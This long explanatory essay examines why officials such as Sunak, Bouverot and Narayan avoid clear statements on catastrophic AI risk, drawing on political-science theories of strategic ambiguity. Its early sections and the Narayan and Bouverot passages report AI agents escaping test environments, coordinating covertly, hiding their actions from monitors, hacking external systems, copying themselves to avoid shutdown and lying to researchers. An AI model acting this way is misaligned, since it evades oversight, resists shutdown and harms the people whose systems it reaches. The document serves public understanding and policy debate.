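# Why officials avoid stating a view on catastrophic AI risk, and the consequences

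## Catastrophic AI risk and what an official view on it would say

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because of how the systems themselves behave. Governments formally took up the question in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, and those attending asked for a scientific report on the dangers. Reporters, legislators and researchers have asked office-holders about the risk ever since. Most officials have answered vaguely, changed the subject or said nothing. Two prominent exceptions came in autumn 2026, when President Donald Trump dismissed fears of extinction and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could outrun human control.

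An official view is a public statement by an office-holder or government about how likely or serious the risk is and what follows from it. To judge whether an official has avoided the question, one needs some idea of what a full answer would contain, which requires understanding the risk in more detail. Most of the worry concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, can write prose, produce computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier models improve quickly, so a statement about what "current" systems can do goes out of date within months.

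### How it could happen

Misuse is the easier route to picture. Someone with a little training in biology who wants to start an epidemic faces mostly practical obstacles, such as getting hold of a pathogen, growing it, and working out why an experiment keeps failing. People tend to learn these skills in the lab rather than from textbooks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of the report that the Bletchley governments asked for, that AI models can now supply some of this know-how. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. If a model does this for anyone who asks, more people can attempt a biological attack, though it is unclear how many more. Equipment and regulated materials remain hard to get. Early trials comparing people using AI with people using only the internet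 found little or no difference, but a later one found that the AI helped substantially.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found the field, gives the example of a system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would understand that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton worries more about subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself while pursuing the goal it was given. Staying switched on and gaining more control over its surroundings would help a system with nearly any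 task. A system much cleverer than its operators might therefore take control from them because, in Hinton's words, "that's the way to get stuff done".

According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would need three things at once to undermine human control: the capability, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot has few such opportunities, but an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions on a computer with little supervision, has many more if its operators let it use cloud servers and run code.

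Chi Onwurah, chair of the British Parliament's science committee, wrote in a letter that in July 2026 several OpenAI agents under test got past their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, its chief rival, Anthropic, announced that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

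Whether anyone lost control that summer depends partly on the definition. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty independent experts appointed by the General Assembly, uses "loss of control" for any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July agents arguably came close to meeting the panel's definition for a while, but they fell well short of the stricter one, since people did stop them. An official who says that nobody has yet lost control of an AI system may be right or wrong depending on the definition, so it is fair to ask which one the official means.

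### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human ability and redesigns itself to improve. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who choose sensible phrases for the press express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes his post and replies from two colleagues who were staying. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He said Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and added that the company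 does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads a related team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

The next day Hinton told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to put the odds of AI destroying humanity in the next ten years at 10% (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Reports usually quote this remark without the rest of the interview. According to a fuller account from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿*), he added that nobody knows how to make a sound estimate, though a figure as low as 1% would be silly. He also said he used to think the danger was thirty to fifty years away, then ten to twenty, and now perhaps ten or less.

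These statements differ in ways that are easy to miss. Coxon reported what other people believe, set the date at the end of the decade, and gave no number. Hubinger gave a number and a window that runs to 2036. Hinton endorsed roughly the same number but said that no method supports it. The Phoenix account attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon, which suggests how muddled the message had become by the time politicians had to respond.

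Critics charged that the companies were talking up their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour incumbents. The suspicion was natural, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But it fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before his equity would have vested, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, so the charge can't be dismissed for them on the same grounds, although it would be odd to tell investors that the company's product may kill everyone and that it has no plan. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, recalled an insider who was certain in 2023 that OpenAI was months away from runaway self-improvement. That is a good reason to distrust the dates insiders give, but it has less bearing on whether the danger exists.

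### Where experts disagree

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that Hinton's figure has no basis in science or research, and that a scientist saying it does not make it scientific, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but he is right that the figure isn't scientific, and Hinton more or less agrees. In an earlier interview, covered in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton called his own estimate of 10% to 20% a "wild guess". He replied to Huang that he was not predicting anything, but wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen. He said you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

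Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was more hopeful in late 2024. Protothema quoted him as saying that AI "may actually save humanity from extinction". The remark alone does not contradict Hinton, because a technology could lower some risks of extinction and raise others. In their survey of the field, Bengio and colleagues describe sceptical views that do contradict Hinton. Some researchers hold that AI systems will never develop the capabilities that loss of control requires, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the wider disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

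Their own finding, published in February 2026 on evidence from before December 2025, was that current systems could not yet cause loss of control. The summer's events have made that finding much harder to rely on. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said in September that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Humans noticed and stopped it, which sceptics can cite in favour of monitoring, but the agents had also hidden what they were doing, which should worry anyone who relies on monitors. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about the probability as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

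### The four parts of an official view

A complete official view would have four parts: a likelihood, a mechanism, a threshold for concern, and the action that follows.

A likelihood can be a number or a plain phrase such as "unlikely before 2035", and it needs a time window to mean much. It can be very uncertain and still count, within limits. Hinton once said that the chance of AI taking over is very likely above 1% and below 99%, a range that most experts could accept but that is too wide to help anyone make a decision.

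The mechanism is how the harm would happen, and it matters because a remedy for one mechanism may not work against another. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder but does nothing about an AI agent that conceals its actions. Restricting what agents may do on a company's servers does not stop a person who has downloaded a model and runs it at home. An official who says only that AI "carries risks" does not say which of these problems the government is working on.

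A threshold states how much likelihood, or what sort of evidence, is enough to act on. In Hinton's car example, a 10% risk is already enough to stay out. A threshold also sets the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the danger level, although its tests had not shown that it had. A government could adopt that rule or wait for proof of harm. Bengio and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in bad rules and waiting leaves society exposed. They also say it remains difficult to judge when a model would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant compulsory safeguards. An official who states no threshold may therefore not have one.

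An official view would say what the government will do, which is the part most often missing from the warnings themselves. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone is supposed to do about the risk. Hinton, however, wants independent evaluators to test models, which he compares to the US Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines.

A government can commit itself on one part of an official view and stay silent on the rest. The United States in 2026 is a strange example. Trump told reporters he had no concerns about extinction, yet his Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline in June. The White House has also set up a voluntary scheme that can give it up to 30 days of early access to new models, as described in Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. The administration has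 taken fairly drastic action without stating how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Parliament could likewise require companies to report incidents without any minister estimating the probability of human extinction. The UN panel points out that aviation and medicine learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

In her letter, Onwurah asked the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, what the Hugging Face incident meant for Britain's safety framework, whether the reporting rules were adequate, how confident the government was in the developers' testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A minister could answer all these questions in full without saying how likely a catastrophe is.

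### Who speaks for a government

It also matters who is speaking. A president or prime minister can commit the whole government, and the press treats almost anything they say as policy. But leaders often speak off the cuff. Trump gave his answer to reporters as he was leaving Dallas, and a remark like that is better evidence of the leader's instincts than of a settled position across departments.

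Ministers speak for a narrower field but find it harder to disown what they say. Onwurah gave Narayan two weeks to reply and told him that she would publish the answer. A written reply to a parliamentary committee goes on the record, and members can quote it back to the minister a year later. Some other documents that ministers sign commit them to less. Narayan also wrote a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, in which he looked forward to AI bringing "security, opportunity and growth" to every nation. The report records that some experts find human extinction plausible, but the foreword takes no position on that, and under a disclaimer the text need not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

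Advisers have access but no authority, so they can be franker than ministers, and a government can drop their opinions without reversing a policy. People may also question their independence. Onwurah's letter raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Someone in that position may speak sincerely about AI risk, but listeners will still wonder on whose behalf.

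Technical bodies know the most about AI but have the least power to commit a government to a policy. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and can report what they did in its tests, but ministers decide what the country does about the results. International panels are even further from those decisions. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and its findings need no UN approval, so its preliminary report in July could state, as Rudaw reported, that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. Governments did not have to agree to that statement and are not bound by it.

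Within a single year, Yoshua Bengio was more direct about AI risk in a speech than in the official documents he worked on. He chaired the international report, which makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent his views. As co-chair of the UN panel, he put his name to findings that make no prediction about a severe loss of control. In his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, he told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that the companies had no convincing technical solutions.

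## Silence, vagueness, denial and stated uncertainty

Officials who give no full view of catastrophic AI risk avoid it in different ways. Some say nothing, some say things that could mean almost anything, and a few deny that there is much to worry about. One way to tell these responses apart is to ask what events would prove the official wrong, since for several of them no event could.

### Six responses

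Silence is the simplest way to avoid stating a view. An official declines to comment or leaves the subject out of a speech. Officials who say nothing about the risk have no earlier claim to contradict, although people may still blame them if they knew of a danger and kept quiet.

Vague officials speak about the risk in words that fit very different beliefs. In September 2026 Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wrote that AI's "rapidly advancing capabilities also bring serious risks". Hubinger, who fears extinction, could agree with that, and so could someone who worries only about online fraud. Lord Wood ruled out only the view that AI is more or less harmless.

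Lord Wood's answer was also a deflection, which means answering a question about one matter by talking about another. Lord Goldsmith had asked what discussions the government was holding with other countries about the need for international regulation of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood described how British regulators deal with AI at the point of use and how the AI Security Institute shares information with its counterparts abroad, but he did not say whether anyone had discussed regulation. In May an MP asked Narayan, the minister for AI, about warnings of existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026), Narayan began with the rules that already apply to AI at the point of use, then moved on to new powers over chatbots and illegal content. A deflection commits the speaker only on the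 substitute topic. MPs could hold Narayan to account if the chatbot powers proved useless, but they could not tell from either point whether he thought the existential risk was real.

An official who says there is no evidence of a risk is describing what people know at the time, though the statement is easy to mistake for a denial that the risk exists. Evidence that already existed would contradict the statement, but if evidence turns up a year later, the official can reply that the statement was correct when it was made.

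Denial goes further, because the official asserts that the risk does not exist or is too small to matter. The French government's AI commission came close in a report that, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), "largely dismisses the risks as hype". President Trump's dismissal of extinction fears in autumn 2026 was also a denial. A denial may be true, and it is clear enough to be challenged. A catastrophe would refute it, a serious near miss would cast doubt on it, and critics can point to any drastic precaution the same government takes as inconsistent with it.

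Stated uncertainty is a clear judgement that includes how unsure the speaker is, such as "Unlikely before 2035, though we have little to go on". The AI Security Institute came close to this in a letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026, when it reported "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A single event rarely settles whether such a judgement was right. Even a catastrophe in 2030 would not strictly prove "unlikely" wrong, since unlikely things happen. But a speaker who later moves from "unlikely" to "likely" has visibly changed position and has to explain why.

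An official can mention uncertainty without stating a view. In a written answer of January 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He added that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously", but he took no side in the debate. A month earlier, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". The first half of that statement is a claim about experts' opinions, not his own. An MP then asked how his department defined loss of control, a term whose definitions vary widely, and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan's reply in March, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*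 (2026), opened with the same words about many experts.

### Why organisations value ambiguity

Vague language is sometimes deliberate. In a 1984 article, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity, though teachers and consultants recommend it, is a poor standard for judging how well people in organisations communicate. People at work have several goals at once, often in conflict, and a clear sentence may serve one goal while hindering another. He called the purposeful use of ambiguity "strategic ambiguity" and thought organisations could not do without it.

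He called one of its benefits "unified diversity". People who disagree about the details can still work together toward a sufficiently abstract goal, because each of them reads their own aims into it. A university can unite behind "excellence" even if its departments would disagree over any definition of it. Ambiguity also makes change easier, because people can feel that they are still pursuing the old goal while its content shifts. And it protects people who already have standing. Listeners interpret a vague statement according to what they already think of the speaker, so those who trust a leader tend to find the statement sensible. If one interpretation becomes embarrassing, the leader can disown it, because the listener supplied it.

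The term "AI safety" arguably let governments avoid stating a view on extinction risk after 2023. According to *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a Tech Policy Press commentary hostile to extinction fears, policymakers were embarrassed to endorse those fears and afraid to dismiss them. They took up a "malleable term" that let them talk about cybersecurity and disinformation while keeping the support of people worried about extinction. An opponent's account is weak evidence of policymakers' motives, but it does help to explain how governments with different opinions could all sign the Bletchley Declaration. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, France signed the international declarations about grave threats while playing those threats down.

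Eisenberg thought that ambiguity depends on the speaker, the message and the listener together, so a detailed sentence can confuse people and a loose one can be clear to those who share the background. He also accepted that a speaker may be ambiguous by accident and find it useful afterwards, so a minister who benefits from a vague sentence may not have planned it.

Later researchers looked more closely at who benefits from ambiguity. Markham's 1996 study, described in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication*, examined a small design company whose managers communicated ambiguously with their staff. In theory this leaves room for many viewpoints, but employees may not feel free to share theirs with people who have power over them. Sillince, Jarzabkowski and Shaw (2012), in *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, followed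 a business school as it tried to become more international. They found that people appealed to common values sometimes to invite others in and sometimes to protect particular interests. A politician's promise that AI will benefit everyone could do either. Unlike employees, voters can dismiss the speaker, but they need some idea of what the speaker stood for.

### Ambiguity that deters

The phrase "strategic ambiguity" is familiar from American policy on Taiwan, where it means something different. The United States declines to state publicly whether it would intervene if China attacked the island, as Brookings Institution's *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* explains. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, Washington supplies Taiwan with defensive arms and maintains its own capacity to resist coercion, but the act does not specify whether American forces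 would fight, according to Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). The policy is meant to deter Beijing, which has to plan for American intervention, and, when necessary, Taipei, which can't rely on that intervention if it provokes the crisis. Presidents have departed from this policy in both directions. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) contrasts Joe Biden's pledges to defend Taiwan with Trump's recent doubts.

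This kind of ambiguity works on an adversary who behaves more cautiously because it cannot predict the speaker, but an AI system does not become safer because ministers are vague about it. Washington is also vague only about its own intentions, and openly opposes any attempt to change Taiwan's status by force. The equivalent for AI would be a government that stated how serious it thought the risk was but kept companies guessing about what it might do to them. Narayan (2026) did something like the second part in a September 2026 letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, saying that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A company might well take more care if it feared a new law, which could justify vagueness about the law but gives no reason to be vague about the danger.

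### Sunak, Bouverot and Narayan

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, spoke at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. Two remarks in Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), one about extinction and one about losing sleep, fit together fairly well in context, although they seem to conflict.

He began with misuse, saying that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, but he did not say how likely this was. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. This is stated uncertainty, because he named an outcome and judged it very unlikely, although he gave no time frame. On extinction, he quoted the statement in which hundreds of AI experts had ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which publicised their warning without quite adopting it. He then said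 that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". That is the vaguest sentence in the passage, because it concerns how people should feel, and they could feel calm either because the risk was remote or because it was close and the government had it under control.

Sunak went on to say that some experts think it will never happen, but that however unlikely the risks were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious", and the developers themselves were warning of them. This amounts to a rough threshold for action, which a small chance of enormous harm is enough to meet. He proposed an AI Safety Institute and an international panel of experts, and decided not to rush to regulate because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. All four parts of an official view are there in some form, and most of the passage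 counts as stated uncertainty. He was less careful in his reassurances. He promised "peace of mind" three times and was "completely confident" that Britain was doing far more than other countries to keep people safe, which could be true even if every country was doing too little.

Reporters emphasized different halves of Sunak's speech. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presented it as a warning in the headline, while Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with risks that were serious but "nothing to lose sleep over". Both were accurate, and Eisenberg would have expected the difference. It may have suited Sunak that each audience could accept the half it preferred, but that does not show he planned it.

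Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy on AI, led the preparations for the Paris summit of February 2025, whose agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she told an interviewer shortly before the summit. The word "today" limits her claim to early 2025, so the OpenAI agents that got past their test limits in July 2026 do not contradict it.

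If only a real escape counts as evidence, Bouverot was right that there was none. But two months earlier Apollo Research, a safety lab, had put leading models into a fictional scenario in which they faced being shut down. Some tried and failed to copy themselves to a new server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. That same month Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit, showed a version of Anthropic's Claude misleading its makers during training. These experiments were contrived, and a sensible person could think them weak evidence, but it is harder to call them no evidence. Bouverot also described the period of the Bletchley summit as "a bit of a science fiction moment", which is closer to denial because it suggests that the fears came from the mood of the time.

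The third case is Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament dated 7 September, three days after Onwurah sent him her questions and a day before Coxon resigned. It opens with economic growth, medicine, public services and Britain's determination to "seize that opportunity". This is opportunity framing, which presents AI mainly as a source of growth and public benefit and treats risk as secondary.

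He then became surprisingly frank and made claims that specialists could check. According to the AI Security Institute's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were ahead of that trend. He told MPs that an AI agent had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. Hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days, and some agents had tried to get people to upload malicious code to the internet. One of the incidents had happened at the Institute.

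Narayan was just as definite when he reassured them. Existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", he wrote. This is the only strong claim about probability in the statement, and it concerns the past. Further down he noted that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. He probably meant the organisations whose systems the agents reached. If so, both claims can be true, because the developers could have contained the agents even though the victims could not keep them out. Even so, the victims' compliance with those standards makes "almost certainly" less reassuring.

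The minister was vague about the future. He wrote that if capabilities advanced faster than the techniques to control them, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". He did not say whether this was already happening, although he had just blamed the summer's incidents on models running without sufficiently robust controls. He gave no likelihood and did not mention extinction or mass death. His plans were specific where they involved money, such as £115 million for programmes on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents. Otherwise, the government would "consider" stronger protections and "step up our efforts where required", and he did not explain what would require it. He did not answer Onwurah's question about whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough, but the statement was not a formal reply to her, and her deadline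 had not yet passed. When Burnham announced on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), the minister had no earlier claim to withdraw.

### Telling calculation from honest doubt

Any of these sentences could come from a politician who is being calculating or from one who is unsure, and there are good reasons to be unsure. A House of Lords Library briefing describes high uncertainty over the likelihood, nature and timing of loss-of-control incidents. Ambiguity is strategic only if the speaker could be clearer and gains from being unclear. Outsiders can often see the gain. To find out whether the speaker could have been clearer, they can compare public statements with private advice, compare what the speaker tells different audiences, and check whether the speaker names the evidence that would settle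 the matter.

Ignorance does not explain a minister's public vagueness if advisers had privately given a much firmer judgement, though the minister may have thought the advisers wrong. On the day of his speech, Sunak published the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and called the documents "a stark warning". His words were not obviously softer than the advice he released, although outsiders cannot know what he held back. Bouverot had helped to write the advice herself. In a podcast transcript on Audioboom, she described co-chairing the French commission's report to Macron, which mostly treated the risks as hype. She had evidently held a similar opinion for a year, which suggests she was sincere, whatever the French security services may have thought.

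For Narayan, the comparison mostly fails because there are too few documents. The closest example is a Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, in which a peer quoted the Institute's warning that a worst case "could lead to catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The minister replied that the government took the Institute's advice "very seriously". Narayan's "significant risk" was milder, but the Institute was describing a worst case, not making a forecast, and a government trying to hide the warning would be unlikely to have let its own Institute publish it. Private advice is hard to obtain. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the Institute's director on 7 September that its July request to meet had not been confirmed until that week. Byrne's committee also took an interest in a letter on AI regulation that Narayan had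 supposedly sent to Cabinet colleagues. Narayan replied that he had sent no such letter, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

Comparing what a speaker tells different audiences can show that they are able to be clear and choose not to be. On 12 October, at Imperial College London, Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", a phrase far more dramatic than anything he had told Parliament five weeks earlier. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan acknowledged the "extraordinary predictions" from people in the industry and said the government took such warnings extremely seriously. He then said that the responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms", and talked about fake intimate images and a social media ban for under-16s. In between, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden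 and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports, he had urged countries to strengthen their defences. His vocabulary changed with the audience, but Coxon's warning had also come in the meantime and could equally explain the change. He gave no likelihood of catastrophe on any of these occasions, and the comparison cannot show whether he had no estimate or had decided not to share it with anyone.

Bouverot was fairly consistent. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* quotes her explaining on a Washington podcast that France dropped "safety" from the summit's name because the word "has a tendency to focus on the risks". That fits what she told her interviewer. The French state looks less consistent than its envoy, given the declarations it signed. Sunak gave one speech to everybody at once, so there is nothing to compare.

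Officials who are honestly uncertain can usually say what would resolve their uncertainty. Sunak partly did this. He wanted an institute to test what each new model could do and a panel to build a shared understanding, but he named no result that would make him regulate. Bouverot said that she wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". This is a standard of sorts, but a demanding one, since researchers may still disagree when a government needs to decide. Narayan gave no standard, although he had a measurable trend in the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete. He could have told MPs what length would make him ask for a new law.

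His failure to do so does not prove that he is being calculating. Bengio and colleagues also found that threshold hard to place, so a conscientious minister might not know where it lies. But this is the only test that needs no leaked papers or second audience, because an MP can ask him what result would change his mind. "We don't know yet" would be a good answer if he also said how the government was trying to find out.

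## Why vague positions pay in politics

An official who knows what evidence would change their mind may still do better by keeping quiet about it. Economists and political scientists have studied such vagueness since the 1950s, mostly among candidates for election. A minister asked about catastrophic AI risk is in much the same position as a candidate asked about taxes. Voters disagree about the answer, and whoever gives a clear one is held to it afterwards. Vagueness can help politicians win votes and protect them from blame when something goes wrong.

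### Vagueness as a way to win votes

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Anthony Downs (1957) treated parties as firms that sell policies for votes. He assumed that politicians want office for the income, prestige and power, and choose policies only to win it. He placed voters on a line from 0 (left) to 100 (right). If most voters are near the middle, parties that start at 25 and 75 will both move towards 50, because each gains more votes in the centre than it loses when its more extreme supporters stay at home. Voters have little reason to study party positions closely, since a single vote almost never decides an election. But they notice when a party is unreliable, so it cannot change its position whenever public opinion shifts.

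A party in this situation wants to appeal to people who disagree with one another, without making promises it will have to break. In a book published the same year, Downs argued that candidates do this by being vague about the issues that matter most. They "becloud their policies in a fog of ambiguity", as quoted in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition* (Aragonès and Neeman, 1994). A vague candidate has more freedom after the election and keeps their credibility. The argument depends on voters punishing a broken promise more than the lack of one.

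Kenneth Shepsle, a political scientist, gave a different explanation in 1972. He treated a vague candidate as a gamble, because voters do not know which policy will follow. Suppose a voter wants very strict rules on AI, at 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The incumbent is known to stand at 4, while the challenger is vague and equally likely to end up at 1, 4 or 7. If the voter's satisfaction would be 10 at 7, 2 at 4 and 0 at 1, the challenger offers an average satisfaction of 4 and the incumbent only 2. A more cautious voter, whose satisfaction at 4 would be 8, would prefer the incumbent, because the challenger's average would be only 6. In Shepsle's account, vagueness therefore helps a candidate only if enough voters like to gamble. Even those voters would choose a precise candidate who offered exactly what they wanted, as Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) point out in *The Electoral Implications of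 Candidate Ambiguity*.

People who worry about an AI catastrophe probably don't like gambles in general, though some may think present policy is so bad that any alternative is worth trying. Shepsle's idea is also hard to apply to governments because he let the challenger be vague and assumed that everyone already knew the incumbent's position, whereas the reticence about AI comes largely from people in office.

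In *The Politics of Ambiguity* (1987; final version 1990), Alesina and Cukierman explain why an incumbent might want to keep voters unsure of its goals. In their model, the governing party wants to be re-elected but also has policy goals that voters cannot see. Voters see only results, such as the state of the economy, which depend partly on the government's choices and partly on luck. From these they guess what the party wants and how it will behave in its next term. That term is the last in the model, so whoever wins it will do as they please.

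The party therefore has a reason to act more moderately in its first term than it would like. But if voters could work out its goals exactly, they would not believe that the moderation would last, and the party might as well do what it wanted from the start. Some uncertainty about its goals makes moderation worthwhile. In the basic version of the model, the party creates this uncertainty by controlling policy less precisely, so it misses its own targets more often. Alesina and Cukierman show that the benefit can outweigh this drawback, even when voters mildly dislike risk. They prove this by finding cases where it happens, so we learn little about how common such cases are. In a second version, the party has a stronger incentive to be vague because it blurs only the information it gives voters and keeps precise control of policy. That version is closer to AI, where a minister can speak vaguely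 in public while civil servants negotiate exact terms with the companies.

Vagueness helps politicians in this model because they are assumed to have aims they would rather voters did not know. A government that privately cared far more about AI investment than about its voters' fears would fit this assumption. If politicians care only about winning and voters dislike risk, the best strategy in the model is complete clarity, as it is in Shepsle's.

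In Aragonès and Neeman's (2000) model, candidates may choose to be vague even though voters dislike vagueness. Two candidates first choose an ideology and then decide how firmly to commit to it. They want to win, but they also want as much freedom as possible in office. If they care much more about winning than about freedom, both take the position they think the typical voter prefers and state it as clearly as they can. If they care enough about freedom, they take different positions and are both vague.

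Candidates can benefit from being vague for much the same reason that two shops may prefer to open at opposite ends of a street. If the shops were next door, each would have to cut its prices to keep its customers. Similarly, if one candidate moved closer to the other, the rival would make firmer promises, and the first would have to do the same. Standing apart spares them both that competition without any agreement between them, but it leaves voters with two vague candidates when they would have preferred two clear ones. Tolvanen (2024) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which politicians choose ambiguous platforms even though voters would gladly ban such platforms.

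Aragonès and Neeman give several reasons why a politician might want to keep policy options open. Someone who has promised little can sell policies to lobbyists later, which is not a very admirable motive. A respectable reason is uncertainty about what one will want in future, and a minister can't know what AI systems will be able to do in three years. Narayan's wish to keep every possible intervention open could come from either motive, and the model does not distinguish between them.

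The theory also suggests that if one party took a clear position on AI and voters cared, the other would lose votes by staying vague. Something like this happened in the 1984 Democratic primary, when Gary Hart did well on vague promises until Walter Mondale asked him "Where's the beef?" in a televised debate.

### Vague and precise candidates in an experiment

It is hard to tell from real elections whether vagueness wins votes. Politicians tend to be vague with audiences who won't mind, and voters pay more attention to candidates they already like, so they know more about those candidates' positions. Even if vague candidates often win, vagueness may not be the cause. *Ambiguity and Representation*, by Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton, describes a model in which the more moderate candidate wins because of that moderation, even though the winning platform is vaguer than voters would like.

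Tomz and Van Houweling avoided these problems by inventing the candidates. In August 2007 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults about how much the government should spend on services such as health and education. Respondents chose a position on a seven-point scale, from a large increase to a large decrease, and then compared pairs of candidates. One candidate in each pair took an exact position, while the other covered three neighbouring points, for example by promising to increase services without saying how much. The researchers assigned the positions at random. Half the respondents saw candidates identified only by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

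Across 2,540 such choices, respondents picked the vague candidate about half the time, with or without party labels. They mostly chose whoever was closer to their own view. In some choices, the precise candidate and the midpoint of the vague candidate's range were equally far from the respondent. When the two candidates were on opposite sides of the respondent, more than 60% preferred the vague one. When the precise candidate stood exactly at the midpoint of the vague candidate's range, only 32% preferred the vague candidate if the candidates had no party labels, and 50% if they did.

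The researchers also gave many respondents a second version of the same choice, with the vague candidate replaced by a precise one at the midpoint. This showed whose vote depended on the vagueness itself. Without party labels, vagueness gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With labels, it gained a candidate 2.1 points, and 3.6 points when the two candidates were about equally close to the voter.

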